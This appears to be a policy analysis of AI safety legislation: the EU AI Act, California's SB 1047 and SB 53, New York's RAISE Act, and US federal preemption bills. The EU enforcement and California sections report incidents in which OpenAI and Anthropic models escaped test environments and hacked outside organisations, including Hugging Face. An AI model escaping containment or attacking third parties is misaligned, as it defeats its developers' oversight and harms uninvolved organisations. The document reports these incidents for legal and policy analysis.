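The bigger danger to the rules came from governments. France, whose presidency had brought general-purpose systems into the bill, said in 2023 that the proposed duties were too strict. A presidency drafts compromises on behalf of all the member states, so the 2022 text may never have reflected France's own position. But France also had a new interest to protect in Mistral AI, a French start-up founded in May 2023 that had raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs. Germany, home to the start-up Aleph Alpha, moved towards the French position.

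By November 2023 France, Germany and Italy were reportedly resisting any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators had walked out of a meeting. In its appeal *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute argued against weakening the Act and warned that Europe could fall behind the United States in setting safety standards. Corporate Europe Observatory thought the quarrel might delay the whole Act past the 2024 European elections or badly weaken the foundation-model rules.

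After three days of talks in December, negotiators reached a compromise. They agreed on duties for general-purpose models and further duties for the most capable ones, which could pose a "systemic risk", and made exceptions for open-source models.

### How much time the moving bill saved

The French text of May 2022 was the first to put duties on general-purpose systems. Agreeing on those duties took just under 19 months, until the December 2023 deal, compared with almost 32 months for the Act as a whole. The deal came one year after the release of ChatGPT, when most politicians first took notice, and the duties began 32 months after the release.

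A separate law would probably have been slower. Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position* reported in April 2023 that some members of Parliament favoured one. If the Commission had proposed it that month and it had moved at the Act's pace, it would have entered into force in the summer of 2026. Its duties would have begun in the summer of 2027, two years after the actual date. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the EU has since amended the Act in eight months, but that amendment mostly postponed duties, and large companies had lobbied for it.

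The advocates could save this time only because a suitable bill was already open to amendment. They could not have introduced a bill themselves. The Commission had proposed this one 19 months before ChatGPT's release, with other uses of AI in mind. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT in early 2024, after the deal, general-purpose rules would have had to wait for another bill. American groups look for similar openings in must-pass bills.

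Early work helped as well. When the public began to pay attention, the Council's text already covered general-purpose systems, and FLI had been making its case for more than a year. This supports pushing before a policy window opens, although the bill was likely to pass in some form.

Haste probably made one part of the rules worse. Negotiators were still designing the top tier in October 2023, two months before the deal, and the computing thresholds they chose soon became the poor guide that Leicht described.

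### The Code of Practice and the postponement

The Act sets out the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms. To show companies how to comply, the Commission had 13 experts write a voluntary Code of Practice in a process with more than 1,000 participants, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Companies that had lobbied on the Act also lobbied on the code. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The US government objected too, in a letter to the Commission reported in Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025).

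Campaign groups complained that large firms had privileged access to the drafting of the code and had weakened it. The code still contains commitments that a regulator can check. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. By signing, they promised to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk becomes unacceptable.

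The high-risk rules, the core of the 2021 proposal, have fared worse. Companies were supposed to start complying in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) traced much of the package to lobbying by large technology companies. The delay took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the old deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2027, and those built into products until August 2028.

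The delay did not affect the core duties on general-purpose models, as the website Your AI Reference noted. Those duties were a late addition to the Act, but they began in August 2025, before the original duties on stand-alone high-risk systems. The high-risk duties will begin six years and seven months after the Commission proposed them.

Negotiators also used the postponement bill to tighten the Act, adding a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an official announcement, the ban was to apply from December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the bill. Supporters and opponents of regulation can both use a bill that is already under negotiation, and advocates who have won a provision need to watch for the next bill that could undo it.

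### Enforcement and the research exemption

The Commission could not fine developers who ignored the general-purpose duties during the first year those duties applied. The procedure for fines needed a separate regulation, and FLI was still commenting on the draft in April 2026, in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), almost five years after its first paper on the Act. Since August 2, the Commission's AI Office has been able to seek limits on a model's sale in the EU, or its withdrawal, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

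Incidents that the companies disclosed themselves gave these powers an early test. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

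On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported, in a story that Reuters relayed, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, noted that the investigations could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

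It is unclear whether the Act covers the two incidents. The Act exempts research, and both incidents took place during testing, so some lawyers think the Commission can't act on them. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centred on when a company puts something on the market. A model in testing may not count as on the market, even if it breaks into a real company's computers. The disagreement goes back to the 2023 negotiations, when Parliament wanted to exempt most research and Microsoft asked governments to leave out foundation models that were not on the market.

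The Commission reads the law differently. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If that is right, a company can break the law by assessing risks poorly during its own research, before it sells anything. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape, in May, involving the software service RubyGems. The Commission's reading suits the purpose of the rules, since a dangerous ability may well show up first in testing, but a court could still agree with the lawyers about the exemption.

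Even a clear legal power would need people to use it. Benifei wants the AI Office to have more staff, expertise and political backing, and Uuk has said that requests for information are not enough to enforce the Act. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a company threatened with restrictions on a model can say it has shut that model down and moved to another. Pandit suggested checking whether companies have kept their promises under the Code of Practice, and perhaps requiring them to restrict models' internet access until they fix safety problems.

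If the exemption covers these tests, closing the gap will take another amendment. The bill that amended the Act became law in July 2026, the same month OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so advocates would have to persuade the Commission to propose a new bill.

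## California and New York: a vetoed bill and the laws that followed

An American state legislator whose bill fails can introduce another the next year, an option advocates in Brussels don't have. In California, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a demanding AI safety bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and exactly a year later he signed a lighter bill by Wiener, SB 53. New York's legislature also passed a demanding bill, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to replace most of it with California's wording.

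All three bills reached a governor's decision within ten months, while the EU's AI Act took 39 months to enter into force. Most of the dates below come from two bill trackers, FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* and PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, and from encyclopedia entries on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) and the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (RAISE).

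| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | Feb 7, 2024 | Jan 7, 2025 | March 5, 2025 | Jan 6, 2026 |
| Governor's decision | Vetoed Sept 29, 2024 | Signed Sept 29, 2025 | Signed Dec 19, 2025 | Signed March 27, 2026 |
| Full months between | 7 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
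| Means to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine (first, repeat) | 10%, then 30% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power. Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack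 on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The bill would have banned release if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train such a model, and to be able to cut that customer off. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the thresholds.

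The attorney general could have sued violators for damages, including punitive damages. The largest fines would have applied when a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or put the public in imminent danger. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, these fines could have reached $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a repeat.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed it. The legislature still passed it easily, by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

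### The veto and the governor's experts

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

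Despite his veto, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He called for safety protocols and enforceable penalties, and accepted that California might need to act alone if Congress did nothing.

That same month Newsom asked three people to advise the state on rules for AI: the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. Their working group circulated a draft report in March 2025 and finished it in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, and that the state protect whistleblowers, encourage outside evaluation and set up a system for reporting harmful incidents. It also said policymakers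 could rely on modelling, simulations and historical cases as well as harms that had already happened. This answered a common objection to SB 1047, that the dangers it addressed were hypothetical.

The report took no position on any bill, but SB 53's supporters used it heavily. In a letter, a coalition led by the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, matched the main provisions one by one to four of the report's recommendations. The letter appears in the California Senate Rules Committee's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

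The report also helped Newsom, who could now sign a bill that followed his own experts' advice without appearing to reverse himself. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as building on the report. In the announcement, the working group's leaders said that SB 53 moved towards their principles, and Wiener thanked Newsom for convening them.

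### What survived in SB 53

SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, the published safety plan, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the shutdown requirement, the audits, the attorney general's claims for damages, the customer checks and the board.

The full duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risks from using models inside the company. The deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat.

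The main difference from SB 1047 is that the developer sets its own standard, and the law sets no minimum level of safety for the developer's plan. The attorney general can seek a fine if a company breaks its plan or misleads the public about it. The maximum fine is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the law's full duties.

SB 53 became weaker still in the legislature. An earlier version let the attorney general change which developers it covered. The final version has the Department of Technology recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to pass. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the technology industry's lobbying had weakened the bill. Late amendments also narrowed which employees count as protected whistleblowers, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

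Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, as they had SB 1047. The analysis lists 48 supporters, including labour unions, the University of California, the Future of Life Institute and CAIP, which had already closed. All eight listed opponents were business or trade associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, called the bill's definition of catastrophic risk vague and its paperwork impractical.

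### New York's rewrite

The RAISE Act began as a stronger bill than SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, sponsored it, and the state Senate passed it 58 to 1 in June 2025. The version the Senate passed, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its fines of $10 million and $30 million matched those SB 1047 would have allowed for a model just over that bill's $100 million threshold.

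Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 and treated it as her best offer, which the sponsors refused.

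The sponsors won back several points. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and a reasonable belief that one had occurred would be enough to require a report. Safety plans would have to describe "in detail" how the company handles risks. The compromise also set higher fines for repeat violations, although Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

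The sponsors lost the ban on unsafe models and a definition of covered companies based on spending on computing power. The revenue test that replaced that definition leaves out well-funded start-ups with few sales. Tech:NYC, a local industry group, welcomed the bill's consistency with California's law. Hochul signed the bill a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

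The legislature then passed the agreed rewrite, and Hochul signed it in March 2026, a little over a year after the original bill was introduced. The law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and require further reports, and developers pay for its work (New York State Senate, 2026). California has no equivalent. A future superintendent of financial services could use the office's rulemaking power to tighten the rules without a new law, or leave it unused.

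### The first year in force

Only California's law has a record so far, because SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the RAISE Act starts in January 2027.

In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, made the first public accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI violated it by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summarized the law's requirement as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". He said a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

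SB 53 faced a harder test in July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the incident, and Wiener called the omission a mistake.

The definitions in New York's rewritten act suggest why. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that the act closely tracks California's law. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. A model deceiving its developer counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody can therefore go unreported, so New York's shorter deadline would not have helped.

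SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly. Developers would have had 72 hours to report any model behaviour that no user had requested and that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. An escape followed by a hack would probably have qualified, though OpenAI could have disputed whether it raised that risk. The first version of the RAISE Act that lawmakers passed used almost the same definition, but the rewrite removed it.

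In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had good reason to look cooperative at the time, so the request is weak evidence of what it would accept in a detailed bill.

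Meanwhile, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and, a month later, at the end of September, announced a subpoena to OpenAI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance law is much older than SB 53, so California could have brought that claim without any AI law.

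Better evidence on SB 53 should arrive soon. By January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions, and from that date the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it reviews. Much also depends on how California carries out the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Cuéllar co-wrote, covers that subject. The state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to enforce the law.

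### Did the defeat help or hurt the next attempt?

Leicht and Green-Lowe had disagreed about SB 1047 before any of these laws passed. Green-Lowe quoted Leicht as warning that if even California could not enact a fairly minimal bill, policymakers elsewhere might conclude that the case for AI safety was weak. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht wrote that anyone could now look up which experts had backed SB 1047 and use that support to discredit them. He advised against another fight like it in California, because opponents would blame the safety movement for any unpopular provision in a state law. Green-Lowe thought that waiting would have looked insincere without sparing advocates any opposition.

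New York is the best test of Leicht's warning about other states. Less than nine months after Newsom vetoed California's bill, New York's legislature passed one with the same ban on unreasonably risky models. Only one state senator voted no, so those lawmakers evidently had not concluded that the case was weak. But Leicht worried most about Washington, where AI safety was already coming to be seen as partisan, and votes in two Democratic states cannot show how members of Congress interpreted the veto.

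The votes on SB 53 support Green-Lowe's point about opposition. The Senate first passed the bill 37 to 0, before the Assembly added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed the amended bill 29 to 8 in September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Trade associations opposed the bill even though its backers described its requirements as minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily. Advocates would probably have faced this opposition even if they had not pursued SB 1047 in 2024.

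It is harder to say whether the strong bill, SB 1047, made the weaker SB 53 easier to pass. SB 53 did about as well in the Senate as SB 1047 had, and it won more votes in the Assembly, 59 against 48. But both bills passed the legislature, and the outcomes differed because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

According to the official analysis, Newsom set up the working group as part of his veto of SB 1047, and SB 53 put some of the group's recommendations into law. Wiener and two sponsoring groups also gained a year's experience from SB 1047. This is good evidence that the veto led to SB 53, but it does not show that advocates needed the veto to pass such a law. There is also little sign that companies welcomed SB 53 as a compromise, since OpenAI opposed both bills.

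Another possibility is that the veto limited what later laws could require. Industry lobbying, which Winshell reported, explains those limits better than Newsom's stated reasons do. He had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, yet SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and applied the full duties only to companies with high revenue. The audits, the shutdown requirement and the claims for damages disappeared, though his letter had not singled them out.

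Once SB 53 became law, it did limit New York, because Hochul used it as her starting text. A stronger California law would have given her a stronger text to copy. Bores insisted that New York had proved SB 53 "is not the ceiling". He was right about deadlines, fines and oversight, but both governors ended up signing laws without a ban on releasing unsafe models. In May 2026 Gounardes tried to go further by introducing two bills, one that would have the new office set minimum standards for developers' safety plans and another for outside verification of their compliance. Both went to committee.

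Nobody can know whether a modest transparency bill would have passed in 2024 and saved a year, because Wiener and the sponsors pursued a stronger one. Newsom asked for safety protocols in his veto message, and he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month. But he also wanted more evidence first, and pointed to studies under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies. He might have wanted to delay a transparency bill for the same reason. By September 2025 he had his experts' report, and his office was citing the federal government's failure to act as a reason to sign.

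If a modest bill could have passed, trying SB 1047 first delayed public safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections by about a year. Starting earlier would not have made the law cover the Hugging Face hack, though. SB 53 had already been in force for six months when the hack happened, and its definition of an incident was too narrow to include it.

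## The fight over overriding US state laws

California and New York could pass their AI safety laws because no federal law displaced them. Since May 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and the White House have tried several times to pass one that would override state laws. Most safety groups, which usually want Congress to act, wanted it to hold off this time, so the obstacles that had frustrated CAIP now helped them.

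Supporters of such preemption object mainly to the cost of following many different rules. A coalition letter published in January by the free-market group Americans for Prosperity (2026) argued that large firms may be able to absorb this cost but start-ups cannot. Opponents answer that Congress has no rules to replace the state ones. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said in 2025 that lawmakers had stalled on social media safeguards for a decade and could do the same with AI.

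### Two must-pass bills and an executive order

The first attempt was a moratorium that a House committee added to the 2025 budget bill in mid-May. It would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, without imposing any federal duties on developers in return. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, less than two weeks after the committee published the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it.

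Republicans chose the budget bill because a special procedure lets the Senate pass one with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Provisions passed this way must concern money, so senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband grants. The Senate also hoped to finish the bill by July 4, according to Americans for Tax Reform, which supported the moratorium.

Opponents used those few weeks to organise. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against the ban, and legislators from all 50 states followed with another, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Several Republican governors sent a letter to the Senate majority leader on June 27, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record. These officials opposed the ban partly because it was so broad. ARI's study *Broad Range of AI Laws Preempted Under Federal AI Law Ban* found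 that state laws on children's online safety and consumer protection were at medium to high risk of preemption.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with exemptions for child safety and for artists, then withdrew her support a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the moratorium. That count exaggerates the opposition, because senators who had wanted the moratorium, including its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to delete it once they knew they had lost. *After Reconciliation*, a statement by the pro-preemption group Alliance for the Future, called the removal a serious loss for American innovation.

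Republican leaders tried again that November, this time by adding the provision to the annual defence bill, and President Trump publicly asked for it. They gave up in early December. The news report *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes disagreement within the party, with some members wanting to protect state laws on children and fraud.

Both episodes show why must-pass bills suit a fast campaign and why such campaigns still often fail. A provision attached to a must-pass bill needs no floor time of its own, and members who dislike it must either accept it or vote against the whole bill. But it has few committed defenders, since leaders won't risk the defence budget or a tax cut to save it. On a budget bill, any senator can force a vote on a single provision before final passage. On the defence bill, a small group of leaders negotiates the final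 text and normally asks the chairs of other committees to approve anything in their area, so one chair can keep a provision out without a recorded vote. Adding a provision therefore requires nearly everyone's consent, because two or three people may be enough to block it.

Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order's effect depended on the courts and on how easily states were deterred. States mostly were not deterred. Six months later, Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that states were increasingly regulating AI, though with narrower bills than before. Meanwhile, Congress had stalled.

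According to Biometric Update, the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a law that would stop states from regulating AI development, which the White House called inherently interstate. States could still enforce their general laws against fraud and harm to children. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that companies would again face no accountability.

### The deal offered in June 2026

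The next proposal offered safety groups something in exchange. Jay Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join a preemption bill before persuading Lori Trahan. On June 4, 2026, they published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with four other House members, two from each party. It was a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

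Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill that would trade federal safety rules for limits on state laws. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, much as California's law already required, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office acknowledged that the federal rules would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

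The 269-page draft also covered schools, research and jobs. The other parts important for AI safety concerned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre and given it power to license outside auditors and write rules for them.

The draft drew wide criticism. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

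### The case for refusing

ARI started running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, days before the sponsors published the text. Carson said the bill would turn the "current floor" for state laws into a federal ceiling, just as AI was changing fast enough to need new laws. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft disastrous. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it gave the public too little protection to justify what states would lose.

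Part of the reasoning was a bet about timing. Leicht wrote in *The Flood* in July that the largest safety groups believed time was on their coalition's side. They expected more states to pass laws and more voters to care about AI, which would force Congress to offer better terms later. They thought that accepting a weak deal now would lose them the chance of a strong one.

The bet was reasonable on the evidence available in June. A year earlier, the industry's allies had offered nothing in exchange for ten years of preemption, and now they were offering audits and fines in exchange for three years. Preemption is also what AI companies most want from Congress, so advocates who concede it early have less to bargain with later. The groups also had California's safety law to protect. Because it was already in force, developers would still have some duties while the groups waited for a federal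 law, whereas they had none when CAIP began.

### The case for dealing

Leicht, who had criticised advocates for pushing too hard in 2023 and 2024, now criticised them for holding out. Both criticisms came from a worry about how one fight affects the next. Leicht thought that the draft was very unlikely to pass anyway, and that the lasting damage would come when politicians who cared about AI safety and were willing to make hard trade-offs saw Trahan attacked for trying. Leicht wrote that one of ARI's advertisements used images of a candlelight vigil for dead children, and that the campaign did not mention the draft's safety provisions.

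Leicht also saw a problem in the coalition. Safety groups had allied with labour unions, child safety campaigners and right-wing populists to defeat the 2025 moratorium. Such a broad alliance is good at blocking bills, but most of its members would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on catastrophic AI risk. The safety groups might therefore be unable to accept even a very good offer without breaking with their allies.

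Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, made the best case for what a federal law could add, arguing that AI may become a serious national security problem within ten years and possibly within two. If it does, only the federal government will have the money, expertise and legal authority to manage it, and the government can't build that capacity in a few months. The problem was already visible on June 12, when the government used export controls, which weren't designed for AI, to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public.

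State laws are weaker substitutes than they appear. Illinois requires outside audits, but companies choose and pay their own auditors, who therefore have reason to compete by being lenient. The state has no explicit power to write rules against this, whereas the federal centre could have revoked a lax auditor's licence. Bullock cited xAI's safety plan as an example of how vague a plan can be and still comply with California's law.

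Even so, Bullock thought Congress should not pass the June draft. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure which state laws a court would strike down. Bullock proposed "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress would override state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports only where it set federal rules on the same subjects. He predicted that most of the AI safety community would then support the bill or become neutral.

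### What the July bill changed

A test of Bullock's prediction came on July 23, seven weeks after the draft, when the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which used almost exactly this kind of preemption. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the act would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in just those three areas, and leave alone state laws that protect children and regulate the use of AI.

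| | Moratorium, 2025 | June draft, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules blocked | Most rules specific to AI | Rules specifically on developing AI models | Duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| How long | 10 years | 3 years | No end date |
| Federal duties in return | None | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, emergency orders |
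| New whistleblower protection | None | Only for reports of lawbreaking | None |

The bill's thresholds were based on spending as well as revenue. A developer with $50 million in revenue would have to publish a safety plan if it had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, so fewer well-funded start-ups would be exempt than under New York's law. Only companies with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending would need a licensed auditor to continuously assess whether their safeguards were adequate. The commerce secretary could restrict a model for 45 days on preliminary evidence of imminent catastrophe, and for renewable periods of 90 days after a full finding.

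Under the federal bill, loss of control over a model would be a reportable incident. California's law limits this to cases where somebody is hurt, but the federal bill's summary includes no such limit. Based on that wording, the federal bill might have covered the Hugging Face hack that California's law missed.

Many of the critics changed their position. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause but now called the bill the best proposal so far, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Bullock called it by far the best AI safety bill in any jurisdiction, though still hard to pass. Encode, which had sponsored California's law, called it a step in the right direction. These reactions come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*, which collected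 favorable ones.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson acknowledged that the sponsors had fixed some of the problems, but objected that preemption would start at once, while the market for licensed auditors might take years to develop. The bill gave the government 180 days just to write the licensing rules. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill, also wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready. Carson also objected that, unless the government stepped in, developers would decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits outweighed its risks.

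The July bill's lack of an end date is a step backwards. Under the June draft, states could have taken over again after three years if the federal rules had proved weak. With no end date, they would need Congress to change the law, which it rarely does quickly.

### Did holding out work?

The belief that better terms would come has proved correct so far. The July bill took much less power from the states, and on November 19 Trahan proposed revisions that would preserve stronger state laws. If those revisions survive, states could again go further than Congress, which would address Carson's complaint about a federal ceiling.

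It is much less clear that the fight over the draft caused the improvement. The sponsors had published the draft to get comments and said they expected to change it. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups for the better bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Public Knowledge had opposed the draft but offered to help fix it, and got the change it most wanted. That suggests critics could have refused the June terms without advertisements against Trahan, although the advertisements may have made the sponsors more willing to listen.

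Events also helped. Trahan wrote that she supported a bill at all because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April. In the July announcement, the Republican sponsor Erin Houchin cited an AI system's escape from its developer's tests that same week. The escape came too late to have shaped most of the July text, but it gave the sponsors a stronger argument for passing the bill.

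Another obvious explanation for the November revisions is that Democrats had done well in the midterm elections two weeks earlier. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the differences among state laws. Democrats negotiating in late November could expect a friendlier House in January, so they had reason to ask for more. The revisions therefore don't prove that safety groups' campaign against the June draft worked, though the groups can say they were right to wait for the election.

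The evidence for Leicht's fear about discouraged politicians is mixed. Trahan, the main target, returned twice with better terms, and none of the other five sponsors left. But LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in a record from September, lists only the six sponsors of the June draft. Others may have stayed away because of the advertisements or because they saw little chance of the bill passing. The reason is hard to know because politicians seldom announce a decision not to get involved.

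Better terms also protect nobody until they become law. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still in committee according to the September record. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

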